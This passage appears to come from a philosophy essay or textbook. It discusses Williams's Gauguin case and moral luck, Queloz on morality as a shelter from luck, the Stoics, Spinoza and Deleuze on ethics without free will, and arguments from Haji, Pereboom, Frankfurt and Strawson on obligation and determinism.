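Williams also uses an example loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin to discuss how an agent can justify a choice. His Gauguin leaves his family to paint in Tahiti, though he is not indifferent to what he owes them and doesn't know whether he has the talent. Williams says that only success will justify his choice. Lang (2018) specifies in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that success gives Gauguin a basis for thinking he was justified, and failure removes it. If he drowns on the voyage, he lacks a justification, but his death doesn't show that he was wrong. If he arrives and turns out to be a poor painter, the failure is his own and does show that he was wrong.

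In 1976, Williams and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel introduced the modern debate about such cases, under the name "moral luck". In one familiar case, two people drive equally drunk, and one kills a pedestrian while the other meets no one. Lang points out that both drivers are clearly blameworthy, and the puzzle is whether one is more blameworthy than the other. In Gauguin's case, Williams asks whether luck can remove a person from ordinary moral assessment.

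The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* presents the challenge as a dilemma. Either moral value sometimes depends on luck or it isn't the supreme kind of value, and a defender of the system can't accept either claim. If Gauguin's success justifies him morally, then moral value sometimes depends on luck, because he couldn't guarantee that success. If it gives him some other justification that can count for more than a moral one, then moral value isn't supreme.

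But a defender can deny that the paintings justify Gauguin. People can be glad of the paintings and still think he should have stayed with his family, just as they can be glad that a cathedral exists and condemn the forced labour that built it. Williams grants that the family can go on complaining however well Gauguin paints, and Lang asks what use the justification then is to him. Lang considers several readings. If the value of the art justifies Gauguin, it is hard to explain another of Williams's examples, Tolstoy's character Anna Karenina, who leaves her family for a lover and could have hoped only for her own happiness. If personal fulfilment justifies him, a bad painter who enjoys painting would be justified too, and talent and luck would hardly matter. The driver is better evidence for Williams, because his case shows that involuntary acts can matter ethically, and accepting this doesn't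 require anyone to agree that he was justified.

Williams would tell Ana that her promise matters because her father relies on it, but that other things matter too. If the life abroad is essential to who she is, she may conclude, without inventing a duty to herself, that she must go. But her father could still complain, and she might regret what she had done to him even if she thought her choice was right. If she then failed at the job because she wasn't good enough, she would lose a reason for thinking she had chosen rightly. A defender of the morality system would say that she was already right or wrong when she left, however the job turned out.

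### A shelter from luck

People are born with different talents and into different circumstances, and some are luckier than others. In a later essay, Williams says the point of morality, as the system conceives it, is partly to provide "a shelter against luck". Queloz (2022), in *A Shelter from Luck*, uses this remark to explain why the parts of the system belong together. Moral value has to matter more than anything else, or it would only be a consolation prize for the unlucky. Obligations extend morality's demands to everyone and to every part of life.

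Results often depend on luck, so moral value must lie in trying. But temperament and upbringing make trying easier for some people than for others. For moral value to be completely fair, it must therefore depend on a will that none of these influences has shaped, and blame must fall only on what that will does. Kant placed such a will outside the world of the senses. Behind this reasoning is the hope that human existence can be ultimately just, which Williams calls moving.

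Queloz argues that people had good uses for each of these ideas before they became parts of the system. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus leaves a storeroom door ajar, and the enemies of his father, Odysseus, get the weapons inside. Telemachus admits that it was his fault but says he didn't mean to do it. Odysseus needs to know whether his son did it on purpose, because that would mean he was on the other side. People who live together always need some way to distinguish intended acts from unintended ones. For this purpose, a voluntary act is one that a person does intentionally and in a normal state of mind.

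A problem arises when somebody asks whether the person also chose to be someone who would do such a thing. Nobody chooses the character and circumstances they start with. If blame requires people to have chosen these, no act is ever blameworthy, and people can't use blame to bring others to share an ethical outlook.

On Queloz's account, blame helps people live together, but it often fails if the person blamed sees it merely as a way to change his behaviour, since he is then likely to feel resentment instead of remorse. People must therefore blame someone because they think he deserves it for what he did. Queloz thinks they can do this while knowing that the practice is useful, much as people can know that friendship is good for them without choosing their friends for that reason.

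Queloz thinks we must do more than recognise that no act is voluntary in the system's sense. Someone who keeps the system's standard may conclude that nobody is ever responsible, and that there is no real difference between persuading a man and forcing him. Williams would drop the standard instead. The philosopher Paul Russell calls this response to the problem of free will "pessimism".

### A Stoic shelter

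Williams often looked to ancient Greece for better ideas. Louden (2009), in *The Critique of the Morality System*, observes that Williams's thesis is partly historical, since he treats morality as an unfortunate modern offshoot of ethics. Queloz and van Ackeren, in *Virtue Ethics and the Morality System*, argue that a return to the ancient virtues might not leave the morality system behind. They identify four requirements for a shelter from luck and find that the Stoics, an ancient school of philosophers, met them all without Kant's idea of moral obligation.

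| Requirement | Kant | The Stoics |
|---|---|---|
| There is a special kind of good | Moral goodness, as against talent or wit | Virtue, as against health or wealth |
| It is the only good that ultimately matters | A good will | Virtue, the only thing that is good at all |
| Everyone can attain it, whatever their luck | Reason can move the will without help from inclination | Reason can accept or reject any impression |
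| Its demands always apply and always decide | The moral law binds every rational being | Everyone has most reason to live in agreement with nature |

The Stoics went further than Kant in denying value to anything that luck can take away. Kant thought happiness was good so long as its pursuit didn't interfere with duty. The Stoics held that whether a man dies slowly under torture makes no more difference to how well his life goes than whether he has an odd or even number of hairs. Some of them allowed that health and wealth are worth preferring, but denied that they are good.

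To put virtue within everyone's control, the Stoics argued that an impression can't make anyone act until reason assents to it. Queloz and van Ackeren compare this to a patient in a dentist's chair who feels pain but decides to sit still. The Stoics thought that people can always withhold assent in this way. Something may still prevent a virtuous man from carrying out a plan, but he plans with that in mind, and his virtue is complete before anything goes wrong.

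The Stoic view has several of the problems that Williams found in Kant's. It demands a great deal, and Queloz and van Ackeren point out that Stoics can't describe these demands as sacrifices, because in their view a man who gives up his health or his friends for virtue loses nothing good. He also has to judge events from the standpoint of the whole universe, which leaves little room for the projects that make his life his own. The psychology is unrealistic too. The Stoics admitted that a perfectly wise person was as rare as a phoenix, yet they thought everyone else was equally foolish.

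If this is right, the division between ethics and the morality system doesn't match the division between the ancients and the moderns. Anscombe similarly counted the Stoics among the believers in divine law. Williams knew that the wish to escape luck was old, and he named Socrates as one of the first to seek a life as free of it as possible. In a later book, *Shame and Necessity*, he turned to Homer and the tragedians for Greek alternatives.

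Williams says, however, that the outlooks within the morality system share the idea of moral obligation. Queloz and van Ackeren instead define a morality system by its purpose, so they can include the Stoics. Whether to call a view without moral obligation a morality system is a verbal question, but their main finding is substantive. People who reject the whole vocabulary of duty can still run into similar problems if they insist that what matters most in life must be safe from luck.

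### Is the target a caricature?

Watanabe (2024), in *Morality as Misconception of Life*, reports a common complaint that hardly anyone accepts the morality Williams attacks. Louden defends Kant by pointing to imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which other considerations can override. Stephen Darwall thinks Williams confuses two kinds of obligation. He accepts that what a person is obliged to do, all things considered, is inescapable, but a prima facie obligation, such as the obligation to keep a casual promise, can be overridden by something that isn't an obligation. Brian Leiter says that only a philosopher could imagine ordinary people overwhelmed by a sense of duty.

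These criticisms have some force. Kant's duty to help others leaves people to decide when and how much to help, and few people outside philosophy feel guilty about a night at the opera. But Williams claims only that obligation can easily come to dominate life once people let it structure their ethical thinking.

Watanabe replies that the strict view of obligation is only a product of the system, and that Williams mainly opposes the demand that people be blamed only for truly voluntary acts. In an earlier essay, Williams defined moral obligations as the "oughts" to which people attach blame and similar reactions. Watanabe also finds the demand for voluntariness well beyond Kant, since many philosophers hold that people are blameworthy for an act only if they could have done otherwise.

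This is a fair reply about Kant, who traced even a thief's character to a free choice. But it gives up part of Williams's original charge, because the argument that obligation takes over a person's life may not apply to Kant's actual doctrine of duty. It is also less clear that ordinary people demand what Kant does. They excuse a man who couldn't help what he did, but they don't usually ask whether he chose his own character. Williams agrees, and thinks everyday blame works because people attempt less with it than the system requires.

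Williams can still say that ordinary people have both attitudes. Someone may condemn a murderer without hesitation and then, on hearing about the murderer's terrible childhood, wonder whether anybody can really deserve blame. This reaction seems common enough to show that Williams is attacking an idea people actually hold, but not that the demand for complete voluntariness governs how they usually blame each other.

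Blum makes a different objection in *Ethics and Morality*. Williams emphasises that people judge one another's feelings and characters, which are never entirely voluntary. Blum replies that the virtue tradition also requires some voluntariness. If a person had no control over a feeling, or over anything that led to it, the feeling would not be open to ethical assessment. A man can be criticised for his jealousy partly because he could have done something about it.

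Blum is right that concern with the voluntary doesn't distinguish morality from ethics. Williams can agree, since he thinks every society needs the distinction Telemachus draws between the voluntary and the involuntary. But he rejects the further demand that a person's control go all the way back to a self that upbringing and temperament have not shaped.

But if some control is necessary, it is natural to ask how much, and why a man whose upbringing left him almost no chance to change should answer for his jealousy as much as one who had every chance. Williams says that such questions are useful only up to a point. Anyone who cares about fairness may find it hard to stop asking them there, and this is probably the best reason for staying inside the system. Blum's condition doesn't apply to the driver who killed the child, because the driver's agent-regret isn't a judgment on his character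 and so doesn't require him to have had any control over the death.

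## Spinoza and Deleuze: an ethics without free will

Williams thought people could go on blaming one another if they stopped requiring that the person blamed have complete control. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) went further. He held that nobody has free will, and that people believe in sin and merit only because they mistakenly think they have it. His main book, the *Ethics* (1677), still sets out how people should live.

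Spinoza set out the *Ethics* like a geometry text, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. In Part III, he says he will treat human desires as if they were lines, planes and solids, and complains that other writers imagine man in nature as "a kingdom within a kingdom". He thinks there is one infinite being, which he calls God or Nature, and that everything, including every human decision, follows from it as necessarily as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from what a triangle is.

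### Why people think they are free

In the appendix to Part I, Spinoza says that people believe in free will because they are conscious of their desires but born ignorant of the causes of things. They know what they want but not what made them want it, so they conclude that nothing did. A drunk man, for instance, thinks he speaks freely when he says things he will regret once sober.

Spinoza rejects the objection that people can at least choose whether to speak or keep quiet. He says the world would be much happier if they could, since people control their tongues worse than almost anything else. He adds that people sometimes dream of deciding to speak, and the decision feels the same as a waking one, so the feeling of deciding freely can't show that a decision has no cause.

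These examples show that people can feel free when they are not, but an opponent could accept this and still say that the sober man is free. Spinoza relies on his account of God or Nature for the claim that nobody is free. A reader who rejects that account needs another argument for determinism.

Spinoza thinks the same ignorance misleads people about the world. Because they act for purposes, they assume nature does too, and that someone made the sea to breed fish for them. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they ask why the wind was blowing and why he was passing just then, and go on asking until they reach the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance". They imagine God as a ruler with human freedom and themselves as his free subjects, and so they talk of sin and merit.

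Spinoza still calls a person free if he is led by reason and understands what he is doing, and a slave if he is led by emotion alone. This is close to what Sidgwick called Good or Rational freedom. Spinoza rejects the other kind that Sidgwick distinguished, the power to choose either good or evil. He therefore avoids the contradiction Sidgwick found in Kant, but he can't say that wrongdoers deserve blame on the ground that they could have chosen otherwise.

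### What "good" and "bad" mean

According to Spinoza, everything strives to continue existing, and this striving is its essence. In human beings, it appears as desire. He says that people judge things good because they want them, rather than the other way around.

In Part IV of the *Ethics*, Spinoza defines "good" more strictly than as whatever someone happens to want. Good is what we certainly know to be useful to us, and bad is what we certainly know to stand in the way of some good. What is useful to a person is what preserves him and increases his power to act, so a drinker who calls another glass good may be wrong.

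Good and bad are therefore not qualities things have in themselves. Spinoza's example is music, which is good for a melancholy person, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for the deaf. He explains "perfect" in a similar way. People call a house finished, or perfect, when it matches the builder's plan. Later they form a general idea of a house and judge other houses by it. They do the same with natural things, although nature has no plan, and say nature has blundered when something doesn't fit their idea.

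Spinoza nevertheless keeps the words "good" and "bad" because people want a model of human nature to aim at. Whatever brings them closer to the model is good, and whatever holds them back is bad. The model is a person with as much power as possible to act from his own nature, and Spinoza uses "virtue" and "power" to mean the same thing. He thinks the mind acts most fully when it understands, so people can be certain that something is good only if it helps them understand.

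### From passive to active emotions

Spinoza calls a cause *adequate* when its effect can be clearly understood through it alone. A person acts, in his sense, when he is the adequate cause of what happens, and is passive when he is only part of the cause. An emotion is a change that increases or reduces the body's power to act, together with the idea of that change. The emotion is active if the person is the adequate cause of the change, and a passion if he is not.

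Suppose a man is angry all day because a colleague walked past without greeting him. Spinoza would call his anger a passion, because it depends on the colleague and on things about himself he hasn't noticed, such as how easily he feels slighted. In Part V of the *Ethics*, Spinoza advises such a person to detach the emotion from the thought of its outside cause and try to understand it. He says an emotion stops being a passion as soon as the person has a clear idea of it.

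It also helps to see that something had to happen, since people grieve less over a loss when they realise nothing could have prevented it. Spinoza observes that nobody pities babies for being unable to talk, because everyone starts that way. If most people were born as adults and only a few as babies, everyone would pity the babies.

But an emotion gives way only to a stronger contrary emotion, so a true belief can't overcome a passion just by being true. In the same way, people who learn how far away the sun is still see it as near. Understanding must itself bring a pleasure strong enough to counter the passion. Spinoza therefore recommends that people, while calm, memorise rules such as "answer hatred with love" and picture common injuries together with the rule, so that it comes to mind when someone injures them.

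Spinoza's claim that understanding ends a passion at once seems too strong, since reasoning often fails to remove a fear of flying. Elsewhere he says more cautiously that people can understand their emotions at least in part, and that overcoming anger at a serious wrong may take a struggle. The advice also makes sense if determinism is true, because hearing it may be one of the causes that change a person.

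### Why a strong person needs other people

Spinoza bases his ethics on self-preservation, but he argues that this doesn't permit every kind of selfishness, because nothing is more useful to people than other people who live by reason. Two people with the same nature who join forces are twice as powerful as either alone. They may fight over a house or a lover, which only one can have, but they can share understanding without either having less of it. Spinoza concludes that reasonable people want nothing for themselves that they don't also want for everyone else.

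He goes further and says that a free person never deceives anyone, even to escape death. If reason advised one man to lie, it would advise everyone to, and people could then never sincerely agree to live under common laws. This resembles Kant's argument about the lying promise, but it fits less well with Spinoza's starting point. It shows that people can't all live together by deceit, but not why someone whose first concern is to preserve himself should die to keep his word.

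Spinoza's treatment of animals shows another limit of his ethics. He grants that they feel, but thinks we may use them as we please because their nature differs from ours. If we should care about others because they are like us and useful to us, those who are neither have no claim on us.

Spinoza thinks justice and sin exist only where there is a state. Before there are laws, nobody owns anything, so nobody can steal. Specific rules about property are therefore conventions, but people have good reason to want a state, since they are too ruled by passion to be safe without one.

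### Adam and the poisonous fruit

In December 1664 a merchant named Willem van Blyenbergh wrote to Spinoza to question his view that God causes everything, including the acts of the human will. If that view is right, Blyenbergh argued, God must have caused Adam's decision to eat the forbidden fruit, so either the decision wasn't evil or God does evil.

Spinoza answers in his *Correspondence* that evil is nothing positive. People say a blind man lacks sight because they compare him with people who see, or with himself before he went blind. Nobody says a stone has been deprived of sight. If we consider only what the blind man is now, sight belongs to him no more than to the stone. In the same way, people call Adam's decision evil because they compare him with a better man, or with what he was before. God makes no such comparisons, so from God's point of view nothing is missing.

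Spinoza also denies that God forbade anything. God revealed to Adam that the fruit would kill him, just as we learn through our natural intelligence that poison is deadly. Spinoza thinks that, for the sake of ordinary people, the prophets presented the causes of salvation and ruin as laws, salvation and ruin themselves as reward and punishment, and God as a king and lawgiver. But someone who understands why the fruit is harmful doesn't need a command to avoid it.

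This view treats a moral rule as information about what harms us. That works well for a warning about poison, but less well for a rule against theft, because a thief can know exactly what theft does and still profit from it.

### Nero and Orestes

Blyenbergh pointed out that a man does the same thing physically whether he sleeps with his wife or breaks his oath and sleeps with another woman. If God causes whatever is real in the act, Blyenbergh asked, where does the evil come from?

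Spinoza replied by comparing two men who killed their mothers. Orestes, in Greek legend, killed Clytemnestra because she had murdered his father, Agamemnon. The Roman emperor Nero had his mother, Agrippina, killed. Both men committed the same outward act and intended to kill, yet people don't blame Orestes, or don't blame him as severely. Spinoza says that Nero's crime was showing himself ungrateful, pitiless and disobedient. He treats these traits as a lack of gratitude, pity and obedience, and concludes that God caused the killing but not the crime.

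The comparison shows that neither the movement nor the intention settles how bad an act is. But Spinoza doesn't explain why Orestes was any less pitiless. The *Ethics* partly explains this with the example of a man who raises his arm and strikes. The movement itself shows only what a human body can do. Hatred may lead one man to strike, but a clear understanding of the situation may lead another to make the same movement. Spinoza applies this to a judge, who acts from reason if he condemns a criminal out of concern for the public and without anger.

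The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote two books on Spinoza, uses the passage about the blow to explain the letter. In his lectures, *Sur Spinoza*, he describes a body as a set of relations between its parts. Food combines with those relations, and arsenic destroys them. A man who hits his mother on the head destroys the relations that keep her alive, while a man who brings his fist down on a drum combines with the drum to make a sound. Deleuze calls an act bad if it directly destroys relations, and good if it directly combines them, even if it indirectly destroys others.

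On this reading, Nero's act was aimed at his mother, whom it destroyed, while Orestes' act was aimed at restoring his relation to his father, which Clytemnestra had destroyed. Her death was a consequence. This ingenious explanation is Deleuze's own. Spinoza doesn't mention Agamemnon in the letter, and in the *Ethics* he calls revenge bad and says that anyone who avenges wrongs with hatred is wretched. Deleuze's test is easy to manipulate. Nero could say that he was directly protecting his rule and that his mother's death was only a consequence.

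### Deleuze's distinction between ethics and morality

Deleuze distinguished morality from ethics most clearly in an interview about Foucault's idea of self-formation, which the legal scholar Christos Marneros quotes in *Gilles Deleuze* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2019). Morality, Deleuze says, consists of constraining rules that judge actions and intentions by transcendent values, which stand above life. Ethics consists of "optional rules" that assess what people do according to the way of living it involves. His example is things people say out of mean-spiritedness or bitterness towards life.

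Suppose a woman refuses to lend her brother money. A moralist in Deleuze's sense asks whether she broke a rule, while Deleuze would ask what kind of life the refusal belongs to. She may be protecting savings that give her some independence, or she may enjoy having her brother at her mercy. In the second case, her refusal is part of a way of living that depends on other people being weak.

Some of this comes from Spinoza, who says that wise people follow virtue from love and not as a law, and that people who condemn vice without teaching virtue only want others to be as miserable as themselves. Deleuze develops the point about Adam with the example of a schoolchild. A child who doesn't understand why two and two make four hears it as an order, and expects punishment for saying anything else. Deleuze thinks people similarly mistake facts about what helps or harms them for commands.

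But Spinoza never contrasts the words "ethics" and "morality". In a letter of the 1670s to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, he calls moral teachings divine and beneficial, whether or not God gave them as laws. He wouldn't have called the rules of ethics optional. He says reason demands that people seek what is really useful to them, and that this is as necessarily true as that a whole is greater than its part.

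The idea that moral values express hostility to life comes more from Friedrich Nietzsche, about whom Deleuze also wrote a book, than from Spinoza. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche contrasts "good and bad" with "good and evil", and traces the second pair to the resentment of the weak against the strong. Nietzsche saw Spinoza as a forerunner, but Spinoza didn't think that moral commands came from resentment. Spinoza says that the prophets were right to recommend humility and repentance to people whom reason doesn't guide, although he counts neither as a virtue.

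Deleuze's distinction is substantive, because obeying a command would still differ from understanding an effect if the words "morality" and "ethics" disappeared. But it may not separate him from every moralist. Kant also rejected obedience to an outside authority, and thought that people are bound by a law of their own reason. Deleuze could answer that reason that overrules all of a person's desires is still an authority above life. But he also needs a standard to call a bitter life worse than a generous one. Spinoza has one, since he thinks everybody strives for greater power to act. If the rules are optional, Deleuze has to explain why someone who is content with his bitterness should give it up.

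### The man who thrives on crime

Blyenbergh noticed that Spinoza avoided crime because it was contrary to his own nature, and compared this to leaving food one finds disgusting, which deserves no praise. Deleuze sums this up as the objection that Spinoza reduces morality to a matter of taste.

The charge is unfair in one respect, because Spinoza thinks hatred harms people as arsenic does, whether or not they like it. In a seminar of December 1980, Deleuze compares a reasonable man with an insane one. Each uses all the power he has, so neither could have done more. But the reasonable man's emotions are different and give him more power, so he is better off. Spinoza makes the same point to Blyenbergh when he says that a mouse depends on God as much as an angel does, but this doesn't make a mouse a kind of angel.

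Blyenbergh then asked whether a mind whose nature suited crime would have any reason to be good. Spinoza replies that the question contains a contradiction, like asking whether a man should hang himself if hanging suited his nature. But he adds that if someone could live better on the gallows than at his own table, he would be a fool not to hang himself. Likewise, if someone could live a more perfect life by crime, he would be a fool not to commit it, and for such a perverted nature crime would be virtue.

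This reply is honest, but it concedes a great deal. Spinoza can condemn every actual criminal only if crime always makes a human life worse. He thinks it does, because a thief doesn't understand God or himself and so lacks the main thing that makes us human. It is plausible that many criminals live in fear and are ruled by their passions, but much less plausible that a calm, well-informed embezzler who has friends and enjoys philosophy must be worse off than if he had stayed honest.

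Spinoza's argument about Adam adds to the difficulty. He had said that a better desire no more belongs to the nature of a man ruled by lust than to that of a stone, since the man's nature includes only what he has now. Blyenbergh drew the natural conclusion that when a man desires a crime, the desire belongs to his nature. Spinoza can say that the crime still makes the man less like the model of human nature, but people form that model for their own use, and the criminal may ask why he should adopt it. Blyenbergh wasn't satisfied, and after visiting Spinoza he wrote to ask again how the knowledge of God obliges people to love virtue.

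### Excused but stopped

Oldenburg raised a different problem in 1676. He thought that if people are in God's power as clay is in the potter's, and couldn't have acted otherwise, then they all have an excuse and punishing them would be unjust.

Spinoza accepts that people who act from necessity have an excuse, but he denies that it protects them from the consequences. A horse has an excuse for being a horse and not a man, but it remains a horse. A man who goes mad from a rabid dog's bite isn't to blame, yet Spinoza says that other people rightly suffocate him. Someone who can't control his desires also has an excuse, but he will still have no peace of mind. The bad effects of wicked actions follow necessarily, but that makes them no less frightening.

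Spinoza's reply rejects Oldenburg's picture of God as a judge. If misery follows from hatred as illness follows from poison, it makes no sense to ask whether the hateful person deserves it. Human courts do make decisions, however, and Spinoza justifies their punishments as a way to keep the peace. When the state punishes a man who has injured someone, it should do so without indignation.

The rabies example shows the danger in this. The bitten man has done nothing wrong, and his neighbours kill him because they are afraid of what he may do. His innocence doesn't entitle him to endanger them, but it gives them a strong reason to use no more force than they must, and so to tie him up instead if that would be enough. Spinoza doesn't mention any such limit. People who believe in desert can say that nobody should punish an innocent man, however useful it would be, but anyone who gives up desert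 needs another way to protect him. Present-day philosophers who reject desert have tried to supply one.

Spinoza thinks that people who understand that everything is necessary will hate and despise nobody. That would be a gain, but he also says that such people feel no pity, because pity is a kind of pain and they can help others from reason alone. He would presumably tell Williams's driver something similar, since he would count the driver's pain at having killed a child as bad in itself. Spinoza says that a man who feels shame is better than one who has no wish to live honourably, so he could regard the driver's pain as a sign of something good in him, but it would be harder for Spinoza to say that the driver ought to feel it.

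### Can advice bind anyone?

Spinoza's rules resemble a doctor's advice. A rule such as "Don't hate people, because hatred weakens you" seems to be what Kant called a hypothetical imperative, which applies only to people who have a certain aim. But if Spinoza is right that everyone necessarily strives to preserve himself and increase his power, nobody can lack that aim. His rules would then apply to everyone, and wouldn't depend on custom or anybody's approval.

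Even so, they wouldn't bind people in Kant's sense. A patient who ignores good advice is foolish, but he hasn't wronged his doctor. Nero damaged himself, but he also wronged Agrippina, and Spinoza's account of what Nero lacked leaves out what he owed her. Spinoza can't appeal here to the state, which in his view is what makes sin possible, because Nero ruled it. He can explain why a reasonable person would treat his mother well, and why other people may stop a man who doesn't, but he can explain Agrippina's complaint only as a report that Nero has harmed her.

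Spinoza would first tell Ana that her upbringing makes it hard for her to take the job seriously, and that understanding this would help her judge the offer. If she stayed out of fear of her neighbours, she would not be acting from reason, though he might remind her that people resent those who slight local customs. He would expect a free person to keep her word to her father. Deleuze would ask what kind of life each choice belonged to, and whether she would spend years punishing her father for it if she stayed. Neither would say she deserved blame for leaving. Her father might still say that she had broken her promise and wronged him, whether or not doing so weakened her.

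## Whether moral obligation survives the denial of free will

Like Spinoza, present-day philosophers who deny free will have trouble explaining how one person can owe anything to another. They also have to answer an argument about obligation that doesn't depend on any view about blame.

### The argument from "ought implies can"

The argument has four steps:

1. If someone ought to do a thing, she can do it.
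2. If an act is wrong, the person who did it could have refrained.
3. Without free agency, nobody could ever have acted otherwise.
4. So, if nobody has free agency, no act is wrong.

The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji has defended versions of this argument in several works. In *Obligation and Control*, Haji (2009) supports step 1 with two examples. A man pinned to his seat can hardly have had an obligation to save a child, and a paraplegic can hardly have had one to walk across a lawn. Step 2 follows from step 1 if calling an act wrong amounts to saying that the person ought to have refrained. Haji (2021), in *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness*, calls this equivalence "beyond reproach", but the philosopher Derk Pereboom rejects it.

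Step 3 usually rests on the Consequence Argument. Nobody can change the past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from the past and those laws, so nobody can change anything they do. Determinism may be false, since quantum physics seems to leave room for chance. But Dana Nelkin, another American philosopher, doubts that chance would help. A random event in a thief's brain might have made him turn back, but that possibility would give him no more control over whether he did. In *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, Nelkin suggests that obligation needs this control and not just an open possibility. Haji, however, holds in *Deontic morality and control* that obligation is incompatible with determinism but not with indeterminism.

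Psychologists have tested whether people outside philosophy accept step 1. *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* (Morris 2023) describes two studies whose participants said that people had obligations they were unable to fulfil. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa thought the questions were ambiguous. When they rewrote those from one of the studies, most answers fitted the principle, at least when the person hadn't caused her own inability. This exception seems right, because someone who gets drunk can't escape a promise to drive a friend to hospital by saying she is now unable to drive. But it does little to weaken the argument, because if nobody ever has free agency, she couldn't have stayed sober either.

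The four steps don't apply to people who do what they should. Suppose a woman repays a loan and determinism is true, so that she couldn't have kept the money. She could still have had an obligation to repay it, since she was able to. Haji thinks she had none, because he also accepts that someone ought to do something only if she is able not to do it. He concludes that if determinism is true, nothing is obligatory, wrong or even permissible.

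Elzein (2020), in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, sees little reason to accept the extra principle. Nelkin rejects it too, according to a review of another of Haji's books, *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Without the principle, a determined world could contain obligations, but nobody would ever break one. Anyone who failed to repay a loan, for example, would have had no obligation to repay it.

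That result is nearly as strange as Haji's, though Elzein doubts that it has any practical relevance for people deciding what to do. One reason to agree with her is that a person who is still deciding doesn't know which options her past has ruled out, so she has to consider each as if she could take it. But people also use "ought" to judge past actions. A lender who was never repaid wants to say that the borrower ought to have repaid him, and uncertainty about the future doesn't support that claim.

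### What "can" means

Compatibilists usually accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 3, because they think people often could have acted otherwise even if determinism is true. Haji explains the dispute by distinguishing two senses of "can". In the strong sense, a person can do otherwise only if she could do so with exactly the same past and the same laws of nature. In the weak sense, it is enough that she would do otherwise if she wanted to.

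Suppose two men have promised to meet a friend at the station. One gets stuck in a lift, and the other stays at home to watch football. If determinism is true, neither could have come in the strong sense. But the football fan could have come in the weak sense, since he would have come if he had wanted to. People ordinarily use the weak sense in such cases, accepting "I couldn't come" as an excuse only from the man in the lift.

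The examples that make step 1 plausible also fit the weak sense, since the man pinned to his seat can't save the child however much he wants to. So they don't support the idea that obligation requires a person to be able to act differently given exactly the same past, and a compatibilist can fairly ask why anyone should accept it.

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom says he thinks that if a person couldn't help lacking the motivation to refrain from an act, it would be unfair, and also mistaken, to say that she ought to have refrained. The simplest weak account of ability seems to ignore this problem. It implies that a woman with a severe fear of flying can board the plane because she would if she wanted to, but she may be unable to want to.

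Compatibilists have answered with improved accounts, one of which holds that a person can do otherwise if the way she makes decisions would respond to good reasons in a suitable range of circumstances. The football fan would have gone to the station if his friend had rung in distress, while the frightened woman might have refused to fly even to see a dying parent. This separates the two people much as most of us would. An incompatibilist will still say that nothing gave the football fan a strong enough reason to go that day, and that this wasn't up to him. Haji quotes the philosopher Robert Kane's view that the two sides have reached an impasse, and treats the compatibilist reading of "can" as the most promising reply to his own argument.

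### Jones, Black and the pears

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, argued in 1969 that a person can be to blame for an act even if he couldn't have avoided it. In Haji's version of Frankfurt's example, Jones steals some pears. Without Jones's knowledge, a man named Black is watching for an involuntary sign that reliably shows what Jones is about to do. If it shows that Jones is about to refrain, Black will force him to steal. But Jones steals for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided stealing the pears, but he behaves exactly as he would have if Black had not been there, so he seems just as much to blame.

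Opponents ask how the sign can be reliable. If it guarantees what Jones will decide, something has already settled his decision, and anyone who thinks determinism excuses people won't agree that he is to blame. If it doesn't, he may have been able to refrain after all.

Pereboom designed a case to avoid this problem. Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction, and he won't decide against it unless he first pays close attention to the moral reasons. He is free to do so, though it wouldn't guarantee that he decided against the deduction. A device in his brain will make him claim the deduction if he ever pays that much attention. He never does, and he claims it on his own. Nothing determines Joe's decision in advance, but he couldn't have decided against the deduction. Critics reply that he still had an alternative, because he could have paid close attention.

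John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, connects Frankfurt's example, which concerns blame, to the four-step argument, which concerns wrongness. He argues that if Jones is to blame, he must have done something he ought not to have done. Since Jones couldn't have refrained, Fischer concludes that "ought" doesn't imply "can", and that steps 1 and 2 are both false. His position, semicompatibilism, is that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism takes away their freedom to do otherwise. He writes in *My Way Precis* that our status as responsible agents "should not depend on the subtle ruminations of theoretical physicists".

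Haji replies that Frankfurt's example shows at most that an act can be a person's own even if he couldn't have prevented it. It doesn't show that anyone can be to blame for not doing something he lacked the power to do, so it gives no reason to think that people can have obligations they lack the power to fulfil. Haji concludes that when Black is present, Jones has no obligation to refrain, and his theft is "amoral", neither wrong nor permissible.

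This is hard to believe. The owner has lost her pears to a greedy man, and whether he wronged her surely doesn't depend on a bystander who did nothing. One could soften the result by saying that Jones is still to blame because he believed he was doing wrong. But Haji notes that if blame depends on this belief, and determinism is true, people are to blame only when they are mistaken about whether their acts are wrong. Anyone who accepted his argument would no longer think any act was wrong, and so could never be to blame for anything.

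Nelkin thinks that examples like Frankfurt's refute neither the claim that blame requires alternatives nor the claim that "ought" implies "can", as long as "can" means the same thing throughout. Pereboom thinks they refute the claim about blame, but he still accepts that "ought" implies "can". Telling someone what he ought to do is meant to guide him, and it can't guide him to do something impossible, whereas blaming him is a judgment on what he has already done.

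### Strawson on resentment

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson starts from how people feel when others treat them badly. The optimists he describes think determinism is harmless, because praise, blame and punishment are useful ways of influencing behaviour. The pessimists complain that this leaves out desert, and look for a freedom that natural causes can't explain. Russell, in *Recasting Responsibility*, says Strawson accuses both sides of over-intellectualizing the issue.

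A man will resent a stranger who steps on his hand out of contempt much more than one who steps on it by accident. Strawson thinks resentment expresses a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill. Gratitude and forgiveness also respond to the attitudes people show one another.

People drop their resentment when they learn that someone meant no harm. They also drop it towards small children and people who are seriously deranged, whom they may see as needing care or control. Strawson argues that determinism gives nobody either of these reasons to drop resentment. It doesn't imply that people never act from malice, and it can't imply that everybody is abnormal. He also doubts that people could give up these attitudes altogether, whatever theory they accepted. If they could, he thinks, they should decide whether to do so by asking what human life would gain or lose.

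Strawson's account suggests a way to reject step 3. "He couldn't help it" excuses a man when it shows that he bore no ill will, as when somebody pushed him. Determinism doesn't show that the contemptuous stranger bore no ill will, so it doesn't follow that he couldn't help it in the sense that excuses people.

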